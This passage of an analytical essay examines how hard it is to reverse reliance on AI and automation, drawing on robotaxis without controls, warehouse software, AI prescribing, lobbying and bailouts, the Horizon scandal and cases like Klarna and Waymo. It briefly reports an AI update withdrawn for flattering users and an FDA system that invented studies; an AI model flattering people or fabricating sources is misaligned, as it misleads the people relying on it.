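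These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that medical devices fall under the later date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakens a duty on employers, who must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

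Even when Article 14 applies, it will do more to protect people's power to overrule AI than their ability to work without it. If the claims office's system were high-risk, the office could comply in year five by having a stop button and assigning a few of its six remaining handlers to oversee the system. Another article of the Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but a few competent people could not decide 1,200 claims a week without the system.

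### More pressure to use AI than to hold back

The law currently encourages the use of AI somewhat more than it discourages it, though few rules require anyone to buy it. The pressure is strongest on people who already have an AI and disagree with its answer, because that answer can become evidence against them. The main European duties that would strengthen their position will not take effect for at least a year. People who rely on AI can also be liable, but they can usually reduce that risk by checking its work rather than giving it up.

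Negligence law could also protect the ability to return to manual work. Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance each year of a long AI outage that would cause $30 million of harm. The expected harm is $300,000 a year, so under the Hand formula a manual fallback would be a reasonable precaution if it prevented that harm for $200,000 a year. By the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, the hospital could not excuse itself by showing that no other hospital had a fallback. But an injured patient could bring such a claim only after the outage, when it would be too late to train the staff.

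## Workplaces and machines redesigned without human controls

To take work back from a machine, people need equipment they can use as well as the skill to do the job. In the claims office's fifth year, restoring software and procedures for people made up 20% of the reversal cost. The office had stopped maintaining screens and forms that hardly anyone used, without ever deciding to lock its handlers out.

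As long as machines are designed to fit into a human workplace, the equipment people need to work there stays in place. If a robot drives down a warehouse aisle and takes boxes off a shelf, a person can still do the same job. But if the robots don't need aisles, the owner can close them up to store more goods. The firm would then have to rebuild the aisles before people could do the work again, and it would lose the extra storage.

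Rebuilding human controls does not always delay a return to human work. If rebuilding takes 30 weeks and training takes 78, doing both at once takes 78 weeks, the same as training alone. If recruits can only practise on the rebuilt equipment, the total is 108 weeks.

### Cars that nobody can drive

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, makes a car with no brake pedal. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the company designed the car never to be driven by a human. American law generally forbids selling cars that don't meet federal safety standards, and many of those standards assume a driver. On 31 July 2026, the regulator NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years, after finding that its car was at least as safe overall as one that complied. The exemption covers up to 2,500 cars a year.

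Adding a steering wheel might not be enough to let someone drive this car, because designers who plan for no driver can also leave out equipment that helps a driver see. The exemption covers parts of the rules on windscreen wipers, defrosters and rear visibility, as well as brakes.

Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, and NHTSA can order all of Zoox's cars to stop if the agency finds an imminent danger, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Such an order would make the streets safer, but passengers would have to find other cars.

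Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla did not seek an exemption, which would have limited production. Tesla certified that the car already met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 cars, though only a small number were in service.

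One federal safety standard requires a brake that the driver operates by foot. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information about the Cybercab, including one about whether a person can drive it with temporarily attached controls (Carscoops, *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, 2026). *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied but marked the whole answer confidential.

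Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and police, describes some test Cybercabs that have an electronic steering wheel and pedals, along with extra cabling, supports for the steering column and a driver's airbag inside the wheel. The basic design can therefore accommodate a driver. The guide doesn't give how long it would take to add these controls to a car built without them. A workshop with the parts could perhaps convert a car in days, but making and certifying enough parts for a whole fleet would more likely take a year or longer.

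A stalled car without human controls is harder to clear off the road. Responders have to call Tesla's support line for help, and they can push the car only if its low-voltage system has power. The parking brake comes on if they roll it faster than 5 miles per hour, and a tow truck must keep all four wheels off the ground. The guide describes what responders can do when a car gets stuck, but incident records would be needed to learn how often they have to do it.

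For now, a city that lost its robotaxis could go back to ordinary taxis within days. Zoox may add at most 5,000 cars without human controls in two years, while Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new car lacked controls, replacing the existing vehicles would take about 18 years. Switching back to cars with controls would then take about as long, and many adults would never have learned to drive.

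### Rules that favour removing every control

US regulators are starting to treat cars without human controls as normal. In 2022, NHTSA defined "manually operated driving controls" while updating 13 crash standards, and its newer proposals use that definition, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In June 2026, it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that people will never drive, though these cars would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA has begun work on eight such changes, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

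NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* explains that cars with manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements. A company that kept a steering wheel for emergencies might therefore have to fit a standard brake pedal and mirrors too, while a company that removed all manual controls would not. The proposal does not forbid a manual fallback, but it could make keeping one more expensive relative to removing the controls altogether.

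Changing the standards would also be harder to undo than granting exemptions. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028 and limits the number of cars. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, companies may no longer need individual exemptions if the agency finishes its changes. Without exemptions, neither limit would apply. The old rules did hold companies back. In 2024, General Motors stopped work on its Origin, a vehicle without some manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Transport Topics.

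### Warehouses and telephone lines

Many large warehouses, including Amazon's, put each item wherever there is room and use software to record where it is. A toothbrush may lie next to a novel. This saves space and makes workers less likely to pick the wrong one of two similar products. But because products have no usual place, workers need the software's records to find them.

If the software failed and the managers had a recent copy of its records, workers could start from a printed list within hours. Without a copy, they would have to search every compartment. If a warehouse had a million compartments and a worker could list the contents of one in 20 seconds, the search would take about 5,600 hours of work, or three and a half days for 200 people on eight-hour shifts. Giving every product a fixed place would let people work without the software permanently, but it would probably take weeks,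 and the goods might no longer fit.

People can pick goods by hand only if they can reach them. In some warehouses, robots run along the top of a solid block of stacked bins and lift out the ones they need. Returning permanently to human picking would mean emptying the block and building shelves and aisles, which would probably take months and might require a second building.

Telephone companies are removing a different kind of fallback, the landline that works in a power cut. Its copper wires carry power from batteries at the telephone exchange to run a simple handset. A phone on a fibre connection needs a router in the home, which normally runs on mains electricity. BT postponed closing Britain's old telephone network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, partly to protect people who use personal alarms to call for help.

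Automatic exchanges replaced human operators long ago, so bringing back copper phone lines would not return any work to people. But people need telephones to organize manual work when automated systems fail. Once a company has pulled out its cables and closed its exchanges, restoring them would take years, whereas a customer can add a backup battery to a router in days. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, expects companies to ensure that customers who depend on a landline can make emergency calls for at least an hour during a power cut. An hour is enough for most power cuts, but Storm Arwen in 2021 left nearly 4,000 homes without electricity for more than a week.

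### Utah's shrinking medical review

An organization can also remove people from a process on a schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of products applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

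It makes sense to check an AI system most closely while nobody knows how well it works. If a fault affects one patient in 200, there is a 39% chance that it will affect at least one of the first 100 patients, and a 92% chance that it will affect at least one of the first 500. But an update could introduce a fault after the 500th patient. If the AI is then treating 1,000 patients a week and a doctor checks 20 of them, even a doctor who recognizes every error would take more than ten weeks on average to find the first one. By then, the fault would have affected about 50 patients.

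The schedule also determines how many doctors are available to take the work back. At five minutes each, checking 20 prescriptions takes less than two hours a week, while approving all 1,000 would take 83 hours, or more than two full-time doctors. The company could probably hire those doctors within weeks, because doctors elsewhere prescribe acne treatments every day. Hiring would be much harder if the work required a rarer skill and every clinic in the state had adopted the same schedule.

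### Software that people have not read

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of proposed code changes that no second person reviewed eventually reached about a third. The developers who submitted them may have read the code, but nothing in the process guarantees it. A company could end up depending on software that no employee has ever read.

People can read the code later, but it takes a long time. If a programmer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, a million lines take about 3,300 hours, or 11 weeks for ten people who each read for 30 hours a week. They might still not understand the code well enough to change it safely. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers have a theory of how their program works and why, which others cannot recover from the code and documentation alone. He thought a new team might do better to start again, which could take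 years for a large system.

Companies already run plenty of old or borrowed code that none of their employees have read, usually without trouble, though someone once understood most of it. One AI can explain code that another wrote, and automated tests can check what the code does, so unread code is a serious obstacle mainly when a company no longer trusts AI to explain it.

Software can also shut people out if only other programs can use it. Suppose the claims office accepts claims only from garages' AI systems, in a format that no person would write by hand. Programmers could probably build a form for people within weeks, because the existing connection defines what information a claim needs. But if the garages have dismissed the staff who answered questions about repairs, the office's handlers would have nobody to call. The office would have to wait for the garages to rehire, which could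 take months, and no garage would want to be the only one paying for it.

### Keeping a manual mode

Leaving out controls can make a machine safer, because a frightened passenger cannot grab the steering wheel. NHTSA has proposed dropping the wiper and defroster requirements for cars that people cannot drive. It expects no harm to safety, and companies could still fit the equipment. But this forecast is for cars whose automation works, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if a whole fleet had to return to human drivers. Even when a machine has controls, they are of limited use to people without practice, as tests of airline pilots have found.

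Tesla designed the Cybercab to park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or opens a door. That may be all the control a passenger needs when a single taxi is faulty.

When people need to operate a machine, a manual mode can be cheap if designers plan for it. Lifts no longer need attendants, but many have a key switch that lets firefighters control them from inside. A robotaxi company could keep detachable controls for moving stranded cars. If a set cost $2,000 and served 50 cars, it would add $40 per car, plus the cost of a socket in each. The company would need more sets if it were preparing for a permanent return to human driving rather than for breakdowns, because 50 cars carrying passengers could not share one set.

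### Do institutions hollow out?

Organizations have a design too, made up of jobs, ranks and rules about who can overrule whom. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey, argues that AI erodes this design in law, universities, journalism and democratic government. When AI takes over a job, nobody passes the know-how on to a successor, and decisions lose the points at which someone could object. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. They add that people who work mainly with AI have fewer chances to build the trust and shared purpose that hold an institution together.

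They also credit a colleague, Ari Waldman, with the idea that AI may move human judgement instead of replacing it, for example from people with expertise in healthcare to people with expertise in coding. This would make reversal harder in a way that would not show up on a staffing chart. A hospital that wanted its doctors to decide again would first have to find out which medical choices the programmers had built into the software.

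Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions, a much stronger claim than their evidence supports. They present no original data and rely on sociological theory, examples and other researchers' studies. One study they cite found that 54% of people who received poor AI-made work from a colleague thought that colleague less creative. This gives reason to expect friction at work, but it does not measure whether the organization can still do its job.

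The main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which used AI while cutting back American federal agencies. Its leaders wanted to cut staff and contracts anyway, so the damage cannot all be due to AI. Another example is Elsa, an AI system at the Food and Drug Administration that invented studies, according to the agency's own employees. At least some of them could therefore still tell that the studies were false. The claim that AI rarely generates truly new ideas is also weaker now, because AI has since produced original mathematical proofs.

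Hartzog and Silbey discuss other scholars who think AI could even make government offices more transparent, provided that a person remains accountable and staff can verify the system's work. Hartzog and Silbey reply that financial and time pressure will weaken these safeguards. Their own footnotes describe an institution that resisted similar pressure. When commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts for training students on their products, legal academics built free public databases instead.

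## Political and financial protection of embedded AI

The managers of the claims office might meet resistance from outside if they decided to return to human work. Companies that sell an AI system, its investors and customers who like it can all press to keep it, and a government that has come to depend on the industry may take their side.

### Who bothers to defend a system

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake often beats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. American tax filing is an example. In 2002, a group of software companies, including Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, agreed to offer free online filing to most taxpayers. In return, the IRS promised not to build its own free service. Few people used the companies' free versions. The Treasury's tax inspector general estimated that more than 14 million people who qualified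 for free filing in 2019 may have paid anyway, and ProPublica estimated the fees at about $1 billion.

The fees come to roughly $70 a year per taxpayer. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of deciding whether the fees continue. A company that collects half of the fees can expect to protect $50 million a year by paying for the campaign, while a taxpayer who paid for the opposing campaign could expect to save $7 a year.

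In the 1990s, the political scientist Paul Pierson added that a policy can create its own supporters. State pensions gave retired people a reason to organize, and they then defended pensions against cuts. The IRS agreement gave the software companies a protected market to defend. The IRS dropped its promise in 2019 and began testing its own service, Direct File, in 2024. The industry lobbied against Direct File, and the government ended it before the 2026 filing season. Lobbying probably contributed to that decision, but many Republicans had their own objections to a tax collector preparing people's returns. The dispute was over who should supply the software, so neither outcome would have returned the work to people.

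The US government may soon have a financial reason to support AI companies. OpenAI has proposed giving it a 5% stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). This would give the public a share of the profits. The government would also lose money whenever it restricted AI in a way that made these companies less valuable.

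### "Too big to fail" in banking

The phrase "too big to fail" comes from banking, where one failure can cause others. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $95 of deposits and $5 of its owners' money. If depositors all ask for their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly. At a 10% discount, it gets $90, which is less than the $95 it owes them. The sale also lowers the price of similar loans at other banks, whose depositors then have a reason to panic. A government may find it cheaper to rescue a badly run bank than to let this continue.

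Politicians can promise not to rescue failing firms, but the promise is hard to keep. On 29 September 2008, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

A borrower benefits from the expectation of a government rescue even if the government never spends anything on one. Lenders who see a 5% annual chance of losing everything will want about five percentage points of extra interest. If they think the government would cover such a loss four times out of five, they will want only about one point. On $100 billion of debt, that difference saves the borrower about $4 billion a year.

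Governments might protect AI companies because a collapse could hurt investors, because the loss of a service could stop other organizations from working, or because the country's growth and jobs could depend on the industry.

### Losses to investors

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, on annualized revenue of $20 billion. Its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. After an outcry, Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials had ruled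 out the idea.

Warren had already suggested in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. OpenAI did ask the White House in October 2025 for wider tax credits and for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand manufacturing of data centre equipment. But a company would welcome cheap loans whether or not it expected to fail, so these requests are weak evidence of such a plan.

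*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that technology companies are unlike banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. An AI company has no depositors who can demand their money back overnight, but its lenders are a greater worry. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) points out that banks, insurers and pension funds are financing data centres, often through structures that obscure who would bear a loss. He wants Congress to rule out a bailout now, but the 2008 bailout vote suggests that lenders may not believe such a promise.

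The US government did intervene a year after the OpenAI dispute, though without public money. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026 during a scandal that raised national-security concerns. The board said it would not take him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump pressed the directors to do so. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the shares opened 33% higher that day, at $165.57. They had reached $239.24 in October, so by these figures they had lost almost half their value before he returned.

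Trump later said he had averted a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what the market would have done without him. He also had other reasons to act. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that he feared a Chinese company might hire Huang, and that he owned between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia holdings at the end of 2025. Still, the episode is evidence that a fall in AI shares can get a president's attention within days.

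More people now own such shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. New investors could lose far less than that, because they had bought only 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, worth some $95 billion at the end of the day. Most of the rest belonged to earlier backers, including Amazon and Google, so a collapse would also hurt those companies' shareholders.

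Investors have already taken large losses without compensation. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The government helped Nvidia get its chief executive back, but so far it has not bought shares or guaranteed debts.

### Services that other organizations need

A company can go bankrupt without shutting down its service. The telephone company WorldCom kept its network running after it filed for what was then the largest American bankruptcy in 2002, although its shareholders lost nearly everything. An AI company's models and data centres would also be worth more in operation than switched off, so creditors would probably keep them running or sell them to someone who would. The government might have to lend money for a few months to cover the handover, but it would not have to save the company.

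Customers can also move to another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude, but this is much easier for one customer than for all of them at once. If a supplier with 40% of the market stopped overnight, its competitors would need to produce two thirds more to serve its customers, and they might not have enough chips. A government would then have good reason to keep the failed supplier's data centres running. This is the strongest of the three arguments for protection, but no major AI supplier has yet failed in a way that would test it.

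A government rescue of its AI supplier would remove an incentive for the claims office to return to human handlers. If the supplier failed and prices rose, human handlers might become competitive again. By keeping the service cheap, the government would spare the office a crisis but leave it just as dependent on the service.

### Growth and construction jobs

Schiff puts AI at 3.6% of the American economy and investment in its expansion at nearly $1 trillion in 2026. Halving that investment would remove almost $500 billion of spending in a year, about 1.6% of a roughly $32 trillion economy. American output would fall by less than that, because much of the money buys chips and other equipment made abroad, but few presidents would want to cause even the smaller loss.

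Few jobs are at stake relative to the money involved. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 0.2% of American jobs. But these jobs are concentrated in particular places, so by Olson's argument those places' representatives will defend them harder than one would expect from the national figure.

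Most builders leave a data centre once it is finished, and a much smaller staff runs it. The builders therefore have an interest in the next data centre, not in whether an insurer uses the last one, so construction jobs protect AI's expansion more than they protect any existing use of it. These jobs may already influence the law, though. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill presented as a measure on affordability and jobs is full of favours to the AI industry.

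### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users defend an AI system without being paid to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and the company did.

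OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. Some of the warmth that these users missed may have been a milder form of the same behaviour.

The protest delayed the model's removal by about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February despite new protests. A small group with strong feelings could delay the removal when keeping the model cost the company little, but could not prevent it. The protesters wanted one AI instead of another, so their campaign is only indirect evidence of how people would react if an organization returned a task to human staff.

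In the claims office, complaints would probably favour keeping the AI. Customers used to an answer in seconds would notice at once if they had to wait three weeks for a handler, while those whom the system underpays might never find out and so never complain.

### The warning about Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees cited the risk of lock-in as a reason to act early on open-weight AI models from China, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. American companies have adopted these models because they are good, cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs warned that once the models are established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

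A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how a House committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012. But small and rural telephone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report's foreword says that replacing an AI model "can take months of work", though tracing every copy of a model is harder than finding a piece of equipment.

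The companies' own evidence also suggests that replacing a Chinese model would take months at most. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid the developers anything. If a Chinese developer cut off access to new versions, it could not switch off the copies the companies already had.

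The chairs' general argument is sound, even if their comparison exaggerates the time. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the underlying dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, it has become expensive to change. Early limits avoid that expense but will sometimes block something harmless. Measures that keep it possible to stop using a technology are easier to justify on thin evidence. One such measure is the report's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make it quicker to remove a model later without forbidding anything now.

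Concentrated interests exist on this side too. American AI companies would gain if the government restricted their cheapest competitors, and the chairs want to build up American open-weight models as a replacement. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. China's developers have an obvious interest too. Whoever is right, the plan would change which companies supply the AI, but AI would still do the work.

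### How the Post Office defended Horizon

An institution may defend a faulty system because admitting the fault would expose what it has already done. Starting in 1999, Britain's Post Office moved its branch accounts from paper to Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the missing money from subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

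Each conviction made it harder for the Post Office to admit a fault in Horizon. In the first year, an admission would have meant correcting some accounts, but ten years later it meant reopening hundreds of criminal cases. In 2010, an internal Post Office report advised against an independent review of Horizon, warning that any sign of doubt would halt current prosecutions and raise questions about people already in prison.

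The subpostmasters were also poorly placed to fight back. Many said the helpline had told them that nobody else was having trouble. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. It took 555 claimants suing together to win a judgment against the software in 2019. The settlement was £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants about £12 million, or little more than £20,000 each. Parliament later overturned the remaining convictions in bulk, and by 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

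Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and the Post Office was unusual in acting as both the alleged victim and the prosecutor. But an insurer that had accused customers of fraud based on an AI's output would have a similar reason to defend the AI. The Post Office could not replace Horizon quickly even after losing in court, and its branches were still using it in 2025.

### Opposition and the missing comparison

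AI has determined opponents as well as defenders. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

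By Olson's argument, a well-organized industry should usually prevail over widespread but mild hostility. Opponents do better when they too have a lot at stake. For example, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that continues to bar fully automated terminals. Governments can also act against a supplier. The United States removed Huawei's equipment and Anthropic's Claude even though some customers wanted to keep them. In both cases, though, other suppliers were available.

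Cases like Horizon and Direct File show how defenders work, but not how much difference they make. Suppose 100 organizations each discover a serious fault in a system, and 20 of those systems have powerful defenders. If 15 of the 20 defended systems survive, and 60 of the other 80 do too, the survival rate is 75% in both groups, so the defenders made no difference. Someone who studied only the 15 defended survivors would miss this, because they would find a powerful lobby behind every system and have no undefended systems to compare.

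Data centres could provide a better test. Companies often choose a site from a shortlist of similar places, so researchers could compare places that narrowly won a data centre with places that narrowly lost one. If Pierson's argument applies to AI, representatives of the winning places should become more opposed to limits on AI than representatives of the losing places, and the gap should appear only after construction is agreed. If the two groups keep voting alike, the jobs probably give the industry less political protection than its critics fear.

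## Cases of reversal and programmes that preserve human skill

People sometimes take work back even from systems with powerful defenders. The Netherlands and Germany have returned to paper ballots, two companies have brought back customer service staff or kept staff they meant to replace, and Waymo has taken its driverless cars off American freeways. Some of these reversals went much further than others.

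### Paper ballots in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch towns adopted voting machines on a large scale in the 1990s, and by 2006 about nine in ten voters used a model made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines counted the votes, which poll workers had once done by hand. That year, a small group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers obtained some machines and made one play chess. NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, from an American institute that promotes democracy, describes the group's more serious findings, which were that the machines were poorly secured in storage and that someone outside a polling station might be able to work out how people had voted from the machines' radio emissions.

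The government first tried to keep the machines. Before the November 2006 election, officials inspected and sealed them all, and the minister barred certain types. Some affected towns borrowed a different machine, while others went back to the traditional Dutch red pencil.

A government commission then concluded that the voting machines were not transparent or verifiable enough and that paper was the best method, according to NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*. The machines lost their legal basis in less than a month. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) reports that the government announced on 27 September 2007 that it would withdraw the rules for approving machines, a court decertified every Nedap machine four days later, and Parliament withdrew the rules on 21 October. Within a year of the commission's report, the government decided to return fully to paper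 ballots and hand counting, and Nedap's appeals failed.

Germany had less to undo because only 39 voting districts used voting machines at the 2005 federal election, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009), and about 4% of voters used them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Nobody had shown that a machine had miscounted, and the court let the 2005 result stand. The court did not rule out machines that record each vote in a second way, but NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* found no further moves to adopt any.

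Hand counting costs each voter very little. The Netherlands has roughly 10,000 polling stations. If hand counting kept five people at each for an extra three hours, at €15 an hour, it would cost €2.25 million, or less than 25 cents for each of nearly ten million voters. Blind voters lost more, because paper ballots are harder for them to use, and the Dutch government was still testing new designs for them in 2013. A slow fallback is also acceptable in elections, because a country can wait until morning for the result.

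Money already spent on voting machines did not prevent these returns. Ireland spent more than €50 million on Nedap machines, tried them in a few constituencies in 2002 and sold them for scrap ten years later.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI customer service agent in early 2024, laid off staff and paused hiring. Customers complained of generic answers, and in May 2025 the company began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a person.

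Even so, Klarna's AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents by late 2025, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million over a year, but its active users increased by 32%, so spending per user fell from about 49 cents to 44.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still cited Klarna as a leading example of a company returning to human workers, along with Ford, which had recruited experienced engineers. Klarna has restored access to human agents for customers who need them, but Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects its workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would reach that size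 in two years if it stopped hiring, so his forecast leaves room to replace about half the people who leave.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision sooner. In July 2025, it announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service staff. The bank expected the bot to cut 2,000 calls a week, according to The Market Online, but calls increased. Managers offered overtime and had team leaders answer calls. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. By late August, the bank had apologized and let the 45 staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payment.

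These were fewer than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff, by Information Age's figure, and the bank has cut far more jobs since. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 job cuts in 2026, although the bank says over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles. Many of the jobs were in technology, and the union blames offshoring as well as AI. The bank is also extending an AI agent that directs customers to support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

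Its competitor NAB, another of Australia's four biggest banks, is also cutting 2,500 staff, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). In November, the heads of all four banks faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

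### Waymo leaves the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

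The Miami Herald reported that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May to improve its software around construction zones and flooded roads. Waymo later resumed those rides, but it now needs the DMV's agreement to return to California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

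Passengers could still take a Waymo on city streets or hire a human driver for a faster trip. No driver had to relearn anything, because people had been driving on the same freeways all along. But the change may not have made those passengers safer. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles, so its record against human drivers on freeways alone could be better or worse.

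### The five cases compared

| | Dutch voting | German voting | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the old method survive? | Yes, some towns used paper in 2006 | Yes, in most of the country | Yes, people still took harder questions | Yes | Yes |
| Were skilled people available? | Yes, and counting is easy to teach | Yes | Partly, after layoffs | Yes, the same staff | Yes, millions of drivers |
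| Did rivals face the same rule? | Yes, nationwide | Yes, nationwide | No | No | No, the order covered only Waymo |
| Was there a clear failure to blame? | Yes, a public demonstration | No known miscount | Complaints, though Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction | Yes, calls rose | Yes, repeated incidents |
| Cost per user | Cents per election, more for some disabled voters | Probably similar | About 44 cents a quarter for all service and operations | Probably under A$1 a year | A slower trip or a different car |
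| What happened next | Paper ever since | Paper ever since | AI does more work than before | Further job cuts | Undecided |

In all five cases, the old method was still in use and somebody nearby knew how to do it. The claims office was in the same position in its first year. None of the five organizations had to recreate a lost skill, so we can infer little from them about what the office could do in year five. The burden on most users was also small.

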